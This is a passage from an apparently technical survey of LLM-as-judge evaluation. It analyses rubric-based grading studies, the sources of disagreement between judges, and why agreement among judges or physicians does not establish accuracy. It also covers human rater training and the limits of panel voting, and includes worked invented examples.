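Gunjal and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with four different judges and scored the resulting models on medical questions. A higher score means the judge gave more useful feedback during training.

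| Judge used in training | Without rubric | With rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 22.0% | 26.7% | +4.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 25.0% | +0.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 25.4% | 26.2% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | +2.6 |

The smallest judge, at 7B, gained most, as the claim predicts. But the 14B judge gained less than the 32B one, and GPT-4o mini, whose size OpenAI has not published, gained more than either. The range of results across all four judges shrank only from 3.4 to 2.9 points, and without the 7B judge it grew from 0.5 to 2.9. Gunjal and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

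Rubrics probably help very small judges, especially when the criteria contain knowledge the judges lack. The evidence does not establish that the benefit falls steadily as judges get larger, or that separate verdicts would have the same effect.

### Judges of tool-using agents

AgentJudgeBench measures agreement between judges and their accuracy on the same material. Verma and colleagues generated 3,808 tasks from 15 business areas. Each task contains a user request, 8 to 19 available tools and a reference plan of two to five tool calls. Each request has easy, medium and hard versions, and the hard version leaves more unsaid. Five models, from SmolLM3 3B to GPT-5.4, wrote plans for these requests.

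Six judges then graded the plans: GPT-OSS 20B, QwQ-32B, GPT-OSS 120B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. In one call, the judge gave separate scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the choice of tools, their parameters, their order and how fully the plan covered the request. Each judge graded every plan once with the reference plan and once without it. A program scored the same four aspects by comparing the plan with the reference. If the program's score for one aspect is p and the judge's is l, their agreement is 1 − |p − l|.

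| Measure | With reference plan | Without reference plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average raw agreement between two judges | 79.1% | 92.6% |
| Average kappa between two judges | 0.419 | 0.559 |
| Correlation between kappa and difference in size | −0.171 | −0.825 |

The last row is a rank correlation, which would be −1 if a larger difference in size always went with a lower kappa. Judges of similar size agreed most without a reference plan, but this pattern disappeared when there was one. With a plan, GPT-OSS 20B agreed about as well with GPT-5.4 (kappa 0.419) as with GPT-OSS 120B (0.414).

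The figure of −0.825 is less precise than it looks. Verma and colleagues ranked the six judges by number of parameters, but the developers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 don't publish parameter counts, so the order of half the judges is partly a guess. The judges also form only 15 pairs, and these aren't independent, because each judge appears in five of them.

The reference plan also didn't bring the judges closer together overall, since both raw agreement and kappa were lower with it. Verma and colleagues attribute the high raw agreement without the plan to the prompt's default of full marks, which makes judges agree more often by chance. But this doesn't explain why kappa was also higher without the plan, because kappa already subtracts chance agreement, which was roughly 83% without the plan and 64% with it.

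A better explanation is that the judges used the reference plan differently. When they saw the plan, their agreement with the program on the order of tool calls ranged from 64.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 86.4% for GPT-OSS 20B. Without it, all six were between 79.4% and 80.7%. On the choice of tools, seeing the plan raised QwQ-32B's agreement from 82.0% to 88.5% and lowered GPT-OSS 20B's from 81.7% to 70.7%.

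The judges were also close in accuracy on hard requests without a reference plan. Verma and colleagues report that all six agreed with the program 77% to 82% of the time, and conclude that greater ability can't raise a judge's agreement above this level. The results for individual models vary more. The last column shows the approximate agreement of a script that gives every plan full marks.

| Model that wrote the plans | Lowest judge | Highest judge | Full marks for every plan |
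|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.1% | 81.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 81.2% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 79.0% | 74.4% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 69.0% | 73.3% | 65.5% |

The six judges' agreement with the program ranged from 69.0% to 84.6%, depending mostly on which model wrote the plans. On any one model's plans, their agreement rates were within 4.3 points of each other, so the judges converged.

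The judges seem to have converged largely because they all gave full marks so often. On plans by Llama 3.3 70B, the best judge beat the script by only 0.1 points. But every judge beat it by at least 3.5 points on plans by GPT-5.4 and SmolLM3 3B, where they clearly recognized some bad plans.

The prompt also accounts for part of the ceiling. When Verma and colleagues made half marks the default, average agreement with the program rose by 5.6 points on SmolLM3 3B's plans and 4.1 points on Llama 3.1 8B's, but by no more than 1 point on the other models' plans. A prompt that favours full marks can therefore make a weak judge and a strong one look equally accurate.

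## Where the remaining disagreement comes from

Pan and colleagues attribute the 12-point gap that remained between their three judges to differences in capability. But two judges can give different verdicts on the same criterion for at least five reasons, and each one needs a different remedy:

- **Missed or misread evidence:** one judge overlooks a passage or misunderstands it.
- **Leniency:** both judges see the same evidence, but one generally demands less before it marks a criterion as met.
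- **Two readings:** the wording allows two different requirements, and each judge applies a different one.
- **A borderline answer:** both judges apply the same requirement, but the answer is so close to the line that either verdict is defensible.
- **Run-to-run noise:** one of the judges would have given a different verdict on another run.

### Five explanations for one verdict

In an invented example, a model has to play a gruff ship's cook in 1850, and one criterion is "stays in the assigned persona". A user asks how to store onions. The model grumbles about the damp for three paragraphs, mentions a refrigerator in the fourth, and ends with a polite summary. Judge A marks the criterion as met and judge B does not.

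| Source | What may have happened | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed evidence | A overlooked the refrigerator | A changes its verdict when the prompt quotes that sentence |
| Leniency | Both noticed the refrigerator, but A forgives a single slip | A also marks more criteria as met than B on other answers of this kind |
| Two readings | A takes "persona" to mean voice, and B includes what a cook in 1850 could know | The judges agree once voice and historical detail are separate criteria |
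| Borderline answer | Both consider only the voice, and the polite ending weakens it | The judges agree if the ending is gruff, or if the whole reply is polite |
| Noise | A would answer "unmet" in four runs out of ten | A's verdict changes when it grades the same reply again |

A difference in leniency matters only for answers that fall between the two judges' thresholds. It tends to produce disagreements in which the more lenient judge passes the answer and the stricter one fails it, while equally strict judges should disagree in both directions on borderline answers.

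The direction of the disagreements gives a rough estimate of how much leniency contributes. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, Gemini 3 Flash was stricter than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 148 of 600 disagreements, which a constant difference in leniency can't explain. If the other sources of disagreement produced about as many in the opposite direction, roughly 300 remain, or half of the total. These could come from leniency, or from Gemini 3 Flash overlooking failures that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found.

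Noise is the easiest source of disagreement to measure, but many wrong verdicts are stable across repeated runs. Peng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B grade a set of coding criteria nine times. It was wrong in most runs on 19.8% of the criteria, and a single run on those criteria was right only 10.5% of the time. Voting across runs reinforces such errors, and the judge's overall score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

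### Errors that leading judges don't share

Peng and colleagues compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on RuVerBench. The average overlap was only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding trajectories. They conclude that errors depend more on the judge than on the criterion's difficulty.

The overlap is presumably the share of criteria that both judges in a pair got wrong, out of all those that at least one got wrong. If each judge has an error rate e and the overlap is J, then

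share of verdicts that differ = 2e(1 − J) / (1 + J)

The three judges' balanced accuracies suggest average error rates of about 7% on reports and 13% on coding trajectories. Two of them would then disagree on about 11% of report criteria and 17% of coding criteria, even with separate calls and a lot of reasoning.

If the judges' errors were independent, J would be e / (2 − e), or about 4% on reports and 7% on trajectories. The actual overlap is three to four times as high, so some criteria must be difficult for all three judges.

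Peng and colleagues read the wrong verdicts and found two main kinds of error. In one, the judge accepts partial evidence. For example, a criterion required a table row to include a study's title, its F-test and its industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B marked the criterion as met because the row gave the market, the period and the main conclusion.

In the other case, the judge adds a requirement. One answer described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code, and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the answer because it didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

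Some errors depend on how the judge interprets a rule. One criterion required a coding agent to read a file before editing it. An agent created a file and then edited it without reading it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted this because the agent already had the contents. The human label was "unmet", which follows the rule's wording, though Gemini's verdict fits the rule's likely purpose.

The same judge could also be strict on one kind of material and permissive on another:

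| Judge | Coding trajectories | Research reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Strict: treats optional conditions, or conditions that never arose, as requirements | Permissive: accepts partial reasoning and near matches |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Permissive: sometimes overlooks missing steps | Permissive: accepts partial reasoning and near matches |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Permissive: sometimes overlooks missing steps | Strict about facts and formatting |

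Correcting for GPT-5.4's strictness on coding would therefore make its verdicts on research reports worse. These profiles are tendencies that Peng and colleagues saw when reading through the errors, and there are exceptions. On one coding task, for example, GPT-5.4 accepted a set of tests because some followed the required pattern, although others did not.

The grading prompt may explain part of GPT-5.4's strictness on coding. It defines success as clearly following a requirement, and failure as clearly violating it or not following it when it should apply. A requirement whose condition never arose fits neither definition, so each judge has to decide how to grade it. The human annotators had more guidance. For example, one of their nine rules was that a plan to do something doesn't count as doing it. The judges' coding prompt has no such rule.

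### Which types of criteria cause trouble

Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria from RuVerBench before they tested the judges, so it is poorly suited to studying the effects of vague wording. RubricEval retains more ambiguous criteria. Pan and colleagues sorted its criteria into 13 types and identified five on which most judges did badly. The table gives plain accuracy.

| Type of criterion | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Average |
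|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 73.5% | 86.6% | 66.3% | 72.4% | 74.7% |
| Persona | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.0% | 77.6% | 75.6% |
| Quality | 74.8% | 83.2% | 72.5% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| Topic scope | 72.9% | 83.5% | 72.9% | 78.4% | 76.9% |
| Format structure | 75.9% | 86.1% | 66.8% | 84.9% | 78.4% |
| All 13 types | 77.5% | 86.2% | 71.2% | 81.4% | 79.1% |

These five types have the lowest averages of the 13, but they are at most 4.4 points below the overall figure. The choice of judge matters more, since gpt-oss-120b scores 15 points higher than GPT-4o overall. GPT-4o even does slightly better on persona, quality and topic scope than on criteria in general.

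Pan and colleagues suggest that persona criteria are hard because it isn't always clear what counts as correct. One of their examples is whether a reply fits "a painfully shy 11 year old girl". A judge has to decide how shy the reply must sound, and whether a long, articulate one can still qualify. They also say that topic scope, quality and task completion lack clear standards. That seems right for quality, where the example is whether each sentence has a clear meaning. But the example for task completion is whether the model replaced every instance of one phrase with another, which a text search could settle, so judges that get it wrong have probably missed evidence.

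Format may be a similar case, and Pan and colleagues recommend checking it with a program where possible. But format criteria don't seem to be difficult in general. On RuVerBench's research reports, format was the easiest of the four categories for most judges. All judges except Llama 3.1 8B scored between 91.7 and 95.6 on format, compared with 82.1 to 95.7 on logic. RubricEval's format criteria are probably unusually hard, because it contains only criteria on which judges had already disagreed.

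RubricEval may also understate the effect of vague wording, because Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which o3 and DeepSeek-R1 couldn't agree, and those were probably the most ambiguous.

### Safety and cultural sensitivity

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, used broadly worded criteria and didn't filter out the disputed ones. Six judges answered six yes/no questions about each of GPT-4o mini's replies to two sets of requests. One set had 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as hiring. The other had 56 related to violence, self-harm and crime. The table shows agreement between the judges in English, as Krippendorff's alpha with raw agreement in brackets.

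| Criterion | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Is helpful | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Is safe | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Explains its decision | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Gives warnings | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Is culturally sensitive | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

The judges agreed well on whether a reply to a violent request was a refusal, which they could see in the text. They agreed little more often than coin flips would on whether the same replies were culturally sensitive. GPT-4o mini refused most of these requests, and a short refusal usually has no cultural content to assess. Judges may have had to invent a rule for a criterion that didn't apply, as with coding conditions that never arose.

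The near-zero alpha for safety on advice seems to come from judges reading "safety" in two ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these replies unsafe, explaining that an AI shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges mostly marked them safe. One dissenting judge is enough to cause this much disagreement. If Haiku had marked 79% of the replies unsafe and the other five judges none, raw agreement would have been the same 73.8%. Haiku's verdicts were also fairly stable when the researchers paraphrased the replies (alpha 0.65), so noise is an unlikely explanation.

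A single judge can also switch between readings of the same criterion. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts in English and Hindi, it sometimes treated cultural sensitivity as mentioning cultural details and sometimes as avoiding stereotypes. In one case, it marked a reply as safe in English but marked the Hindi translation as unsafe because it lacked warnings, which the English version also lacked. The researchers noticed that this judge was better at recognizing appropriate content than at detecting what was missing.

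The judges answered all six questions in one call, so separate calls might have improved agreement. There were also no human labels, so the results don't show which reading of "safe" people would prefer.

### Physicians disagree too

A more capable judge won't necessarily resolve a disagreement about a criterion if human experts also disagree about it. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one criterion applied to one answer, and most had two graders. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met, their kappa would be about 0.38. This is lower than the 0.53 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, though those models judged different material.

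Differences between criteria explained 15.8% of the variance in verdicts, because answers meet some criteria much more often than others. Differences between physicians explained 2.4%, and neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%. Differences between criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether two physicians disagreed, depending on the statistical model.

The remaining 81.8% of the variance includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers to the same criterion. About 22% of physician pairs disagreed, which gives a variance of 0.22 / 2 = 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. By this estimate, disagreement accounts for about 59 of the 81.8 percentage points, and real differences between answers account for the other 23.

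Even the 2.4% for physicians, which measures their leniency, implies a standard deviation of 6.6 points in how often they mark criteria as met. A single physician one standard deviation more lenient than average would raise a benchmark score by almost 7 points.

Borderline answers also contributed to the disagreement. Physicians split in 38.5% of cases where the answer usually failed, but in only 1.9% where it nearly always passed. This is partly arithmetic, since near-unanimous votes leave little room for a split. When Borgohain and Mariathas corrected for this, answer quality explained only 3.0% of the variance in disagreement.

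The clearest pattern concerns missing context. In a separate process, physicians had classified some of the conversations by the type of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with a split | Odds of a split, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear phrasing | 28.0% | 2.55 |

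Physicians can apparently agree that an answer handles an open medical question well. They disagree more when they don't know enough about the patient, perhaps because each fills the gap with different assumptions. But these categories of uncertainty explain only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement. The comparison also doesn't appear to hold the criterion constant, so some of the effect may come from differences in the criteria physicians applied. They split most often on criteria about seeking context, at a rate of 30%.

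### If every criterion is equally vague

Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis can only detect differences between criteria, so it doesn't support their conclusion that better rubrics alone won't do much to raise agreement. They base that conclusion on how little of the disagreement the criterion explains. Suppose all 34 criteria in the data were as vague as "responds appropriately", and physicians split on 22% of cases for each one. Knowing the criterion wouldn't help predict whether a case will split, so it would explain 0% of the variance in disagreement, even though clearer wording might prevent most of the splits.

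Disagreement caused by vague wording can also look like a problem with individual answers. In the ship's cook example, judges who read "persona" differently would still agree to pass a gruff reply with no modern details and to fail a bland reply full of them. They would disagree only on replies that satisfy one reading but not the other. The analysis would count that disagreement as variation between cases, although the wording caused it.

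The HealthBench criteria may well be similar in this respect. Three AI models classified about 70% of them as normative, meaning they call for a value judgment. Physicians split more often on criteria with more normative wording, but the wording explained only about 1% of the variation. That is weak evidence either way, because most of the criteria are normative and the three models often disagreed about which ones are. To find out what better wording would do, researchers would have to rewrite the criteria and have physicians grade the same answers again.

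### What training does for human graders

Language testers have long tried to make human graders agree by training them. In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, Cushing Weigle (1998) compared 16 graders before and after training, using 60 essays from an English placement exam at UCLA. Before training, the inexperienced graders tended to be stricter and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training narrowed the difference between the two groups and made most graders more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained.

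Studies of this kind often use a Rasch model, which gives each grader a severity. In its simplest form, for a yes/no mark, it is

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty − severity

where P is the probability of a "yes". The unit on this scale is the logit, and one logit multiplies or divides the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7.

In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, Eckes (2005) applied an extended version to 29 graders of a German exam. All were experienced teachers whom the exam's organizers had trained, licensed and monitored, yet their severities spanned 4.26 logits. If a grader in the middle of that range were equally likely to give an essay either of two neighbouring marks, the most lenient grader would choose the higher one about 89% of the time and the strictest about 11%.

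Eckes also cites a 1995 study by Lumley and McNamara as evidence that raters still differ in severity after training. *Examiner quality and consistency across LanguageCert writing tests* (Coniam and Papargyris, 2021) reports that Lumley and McNamara found that inconsistencies came back when time passed between the training and the exam.

*The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment* (2019) reports that brief online training greatly reduced the influence of graders' backgrounds and attitudes among unusually strict and lenient graders, at least in the short run. This does not show that the graders became equally severe. In *Rater severity differences in English language as a second language speaking assessment*, trained and untrained teachers did not differ significantly in average severity, and each group still contained five or six distinct levels of severity.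 This study compared different teachers, so it is weaker evidence than Cushing Weigle's before-and-after study.

Training mainly makes individual human graders more consistent, and many AI judges already repeat nearly all their verdicts. If guidelines affect AI judges as training affects human graders, they will help least with the stable differences between judges, which matter most. Eckes quotes McNamara's advice to accept stable differences in severity and compensate for them statistically. But a single correction per grader would miss differences across criteria and tasks. The graders of the German exam were much less consistent across criteria than across examinees, and GPT-5.4 was strict on coding and permissive on reports.

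### What finer grading can reach

Separate calls and reasoning mainly reduce missed evidence and slips such as Claude Haiku 4.5's confusion over criterion C31, and repeated votes reduce noise. None of these methods makes two judges apply the same threshold or interpret a criterion the same way. A judge that takes "persona" to mean voice can examine every sentence, explain its verdict and repeat it nine times, and still consider the refrigerator irrelevant.

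Splitting a criterion into smaller ones can remove an ambiguity, but only if the new criteria separate the two meanings. For example, judges may disagree about whether a reply stays in character as a cook in 1850 if it keeps the cook's gruff voice but mentions a refrigerator. Replacing that criterion with "keeps the cook's gruff voice" and "mentions nothing invented after 1850" would settle whether the refrigerator counts against the reply. Separate persona criteria for the opening, middle and end of the reply would leave the same ambiguity in all three.

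Some answers will be borderline under any yes/no criterion. Even with a separate criterion for voice, the judges could disagree about whether the polite ending breaks character. Splitting a criterion can even create more borderline judgments, because each new criterion has its own cutoff.

On a large benchmark, noise and evenly split borderline cases mostly cancel out in the score, so they are unlikely to explain the 12-point gap between Pan and colleagues' judges. A gap that large requires a difference that shifts scores in one direction, such as a more lenient threshold, a looser reading of the criteria, or a tendency to overlook failures. Of these, only overlooking failures is clearly a difference in capability.

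## Why agreement between judges does not show that they are right

When judges disagree on a verdict, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also all agree and still be wrong. If a benchmark designer removed every source of disagreement, so that all judges noticed the same evidence, applied the same threshold and read each criterion the same way, they would agree on every verdict even if they had all misread the criteria.

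### What follows from a disagreement rate

Assume that each criterion has one correct verdict for each answer. Whenever two judges disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share d of verdicts and are both wrong on a share b, their error rates add up to

e₁ + e₂ = d + 2b

Their mean error rate is therefore d/2 + b. Since b can't be negative, the mean error rate is at least d/2.

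The two judges that Rao and Callison-Burch used to grade AI research systems disagreed on 21.5% of verdicts. At least one judge is wrong whenever they disagree, so even without human labels we know that their mean error rate was at least 10.7%. But they may also both be wrong on some verdicts where they agreed, so the disagreement rate alone is compatible with any mean error rate from 10.7% to 89.3%. The upper end is absurdly high for two strong judges, but only outside evidence, such as human labels, can rule it out.

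Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, points out that two experts who disagree can't both be fully correct, but experts who agree completely can have any level of accuracy. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, adds that human labels can't establish by logic alone whether the judges are right, because if the labels contradict the judges, either could be wrong.

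The lower limit also depends on there being one correct verdict. Physicians split on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, so if each case had one correct verdict, their mean error rate would be at least 11%. But 94.1% of those cases had exactly two graders, so most splits are one against one, with no majority to serve as the correct verdict. The limit doesn't apply to borderline answers, which have no single correct verdict.

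### Five judges with the same misreading

In an invented example, five judges grade 100 answers to people looking for photo software. One criterion is "recommends at least two free programs". Its author means programs that stay free, but all five judges also count free trials.

| The answer recommends | Answers | Correct verdict | Verdict of all five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs that stay free | 60 | met | met |
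| Two free trials | 25 | unmet | met |
| Only paid programs | 15 | unmet | unmet |

The judges agree on every answer, so alpha is 1, and they are all wrong on 25 of the 100.

If one judge switches to the correct reading, mean accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, but average agreement between pairs of judges falls from 100% to 90%, and alpha falls to 0.69. A majority vote still gets the same 25 answers wrong. A designer who chose judges for their agreement would remove the only one using the correct reading.

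Real judges make shared mistakes too, as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna did on HealthBench criterion C31.

### Clearer criteria without closer agreement with humans

Han and Kim tested whether judges come closer to humans when rewritten criteria bring them closer to each other. Their five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The judges graded three datasets that already had human labels:

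- SummEval: 400 news summaries, which three experts marked from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as coherence.
- HealthBench: 1,000 physician-graded cases, each with one of 34 general criteria.
- USR: 360 chat replies, which three annotators marked on six qualities.

An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, first split the SummEval and USR guidelines into narrower criteria. The judges then graded a fifth of each dataset on each criterion and gave reasons. For each quality, Han and Kim picked the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, up to five but never more than half. The editor rewrote these criteria based on the disputed answers and the judges' reasons, without access to human labels.

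As a control, the editor rewrote the same number of other criteria (23) with the same instructions. The judges then graded the rest of the data with the original rubrics and both rewritten versions. The table shows how the scores changed when the editor rewrote the disputed criteria, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Dataset | Alpha, compared with original | Alpha, compared with control | Agreement with humans, compared with original |
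|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Agreement with humans is measured with Kendall's tau on SummEval, macro F1 on HealthBench and a rank correlation on USR. Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero.

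On SummEval, the judges agreed more with each other but not detectably more with the experts. Rewriting other criteria as a control had little effect on alpha, which shows that the choice of criteria mattered. HealthBench and USR met neither effect criterion, because alpha did not rise enough and agreement with humans did not change significantly. The fall on HealthBench looks significant by itself but not after correction for the nine comparisons (p = 0.155).

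This is probably because the editor could see that judges read a criterion in two ways, but not which reading the human graders had used. In the photo software example, it could have rewritten "free" as "free to download, including trials", and the judges would then have agreed on the wrong reading. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to annotators to decide what those criteria should mean.

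Three of the study's five judges and its editor are Claude models, so the editor may have used wording that Claude models interpret the same way. On HealthBench, the editor rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria. Those 5 covered 15% of the graded cases, so even a large effect on them would barely show in the total.

For SummEval, Han and Kim compared the experts' marks with the average of the five judges' scores, so the result does not show whether the individual judges improved. If individual judges had erred in opposite directions, their errors would already have cancelled out in the average, and the new wording could have brought each judge closer to the experts without changing the average much. The interval also allows for a gain of up to 0.021. The result therefore shows only that alpha can rise clearly without a detectable gain in the panel's accuracy.

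### Agreement on models and on single answers

Agreement between judges also depends on whether researchers compare models or individual answers. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score answers from 32 models to 100 writing tasks. When they averaged each model's scores, the judges' rankings of the models correlated at 0.99. Across individual answers from the same model, the judges' scores correlated at only 0.72 on average. Agreement was 0.67 on a stricter measure that also counts constant differences in leniency as disagreement.

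The models' average scores ran from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10, and judges can easily agree on the order of models that far apart. The 0.99 therefore doesn't show that they would agree on two similar models, which benchmarks usually have to tell apart.

Song and colleagues also examined how much agreement depends on the rubric. When each judge wrote its own rubric for answers from two of the models, the average correlation between judges was about 0.24. It rose to 0.62 when the judges used the same five headings, such as content and style, but still wrote their own criteria under them. The increase of 0.38 is 62% of the final figure, so they attribute 62% of agreement to the rubric's structure.

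They interpret this as a sign that much of the reported agreement between judges is artificial. But judges with different rubrics are answering different questions, so we should expect them to disagree. A shared rubric removes that reason for disagreement, as it is partly meant to. The result does show that a high correlation depends partly on the rubric and not only on the judges' understanding.

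A better example of shared error is a pitch for a company selling tutoring to schoolchildren in China. Claude gave it 9.3 and Gemini 9.9, praising its tone and structure, although China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. When the judges had to write down relevant knowledge first, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini stayed at 9.9. The judges agreed less because some had noticed a serious flaw. But Song and colleagues had no human labels, so they can't show how often lower agreement went with better judgment.

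### Agreement with each other and with people

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), five AI judges and three human raters scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two judges, between a judge and a human, and between two humans.

| Rubric | Two judges | Judge and human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
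| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |

On the first two rubrics, judges agreed with each other about as much as humans did, but they agreed with humans only 58% and 66% as much as humans agreed with each other. Random noise can't explain this gap. If judges and humans measured the same thing and differed only through noise, the judge-human correlation would be the geometric mean of the judge-judge and human-human correlations. For linguistic acceptability, that is √(0.356 × 0.357) = 0.36, well above the actual 0.21. The judges must share some standard or blind spot that the humans don't.

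The task quality rubric measures whether an answer meets requirements that a reader can check. On this rubric, the judges reached 88% of the human level. This is encouraging for rubrics made of checkable criteria, but the result comes from one rubric, which Mukherjee and colleagues tested on one dataset. The label "subjective" for the other two rubrics is also debatable. Whether an answer contains a false claim is often a matter of fact, though judges and raters may be unable to verify it from the text.

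### Agreement as a warning sign

Disagreement is still an easy way for a designer to find probable errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges' majority answer was right 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed, but only 63.1% of the time when at least one dissented.

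The majority was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 items, and the judges had disagreed on about 251 of those 280. A person who reviewed every disputed item would have found 90% of the majority's errors, but would have had to check 681 items. This review would have missed the other 29 errors because the judges were unanimous on them.

Designers can also drop disputed criteria instead of reviewing them. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, gave each criterion the score

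(answers on which all judges agree + 1) / (all graded answers + 2)

On JudgmentBench, a legal benchmark with human labels, kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the human labels rose from 0.604 to 0.743 after all criteria that scored below 0.80 were dropped. Chen and colleagues report larger kappas on financial reports, but an AI model supplied those labels.

The gain on JudgmentBench is evidence that disputed criteria tend to be unreliable. It doesn't mean the judges improved, because every remaining verdict is the same as before. The benchmark now covers fewer requirements, and those it lost may matter most to users. The link is also weak for individual criteria, with a correlation of only 0.127 between a criterion's score and its agreement with humans. The judges also marked 56% to 63% of criteria as met, compared with 47% for the humans, and the filter did not fully remove this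 difference.

The photo software example shows how such a filter can fail. If all five judges mistakenly count free trials, the criterion scores 101/102 = 0.99 and the filter keeps it. If one judge reads the criterion correctly, all five agree on only 75 answers, the score falls to 76/102 = 0.75, and the filter drops the criterion.

### When a panel vote helps

A panel of different judges can correct mistakes that a single judge would repeat in every run, but only if most of the panel doesn't share them. The table shows how accurate a majority vote would be in two cases if each judge were right on 80% of criteria. In the first case, the judges' errors are independent. In the second, all the judges are wrong on the same 10% of criteria and err independently on the rest.

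| Judges | Independent errors | Same 10% wrong for all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |

When judges share errors, adding more of them cannot raise the panel above 90%. The first three judges bring most of the benefit, and the next six add only 3 points.

Researchers often describe this loss with an effective number of judges. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

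k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In Kohli's test, the correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.39 = 2.6. Choosing judges from different companies barely helped, since the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

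The panel scored 72.0%, which was better than its average member (67.5%) but about the same as its best one (71.8%). On three other tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice when nobody knows which judge is best. But when a comparison with reference labels shows that one judge is clearly better, a simple vote may let the weaker judges overrule it.

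Stronger judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. On RewardBench, each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, little more than a single judge. A panel of six frontier models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges but reached only 91.5%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three frontier judges. Adding weaker judges with different errors can therefore help, but the extra independence may not make up for their lower accuracy.

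These tests used classifications and preferences, and judges' errors may overlap less on rubric criteria. The overlap between the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on RuVerBench suggests a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.25. At that level, the three judges would provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

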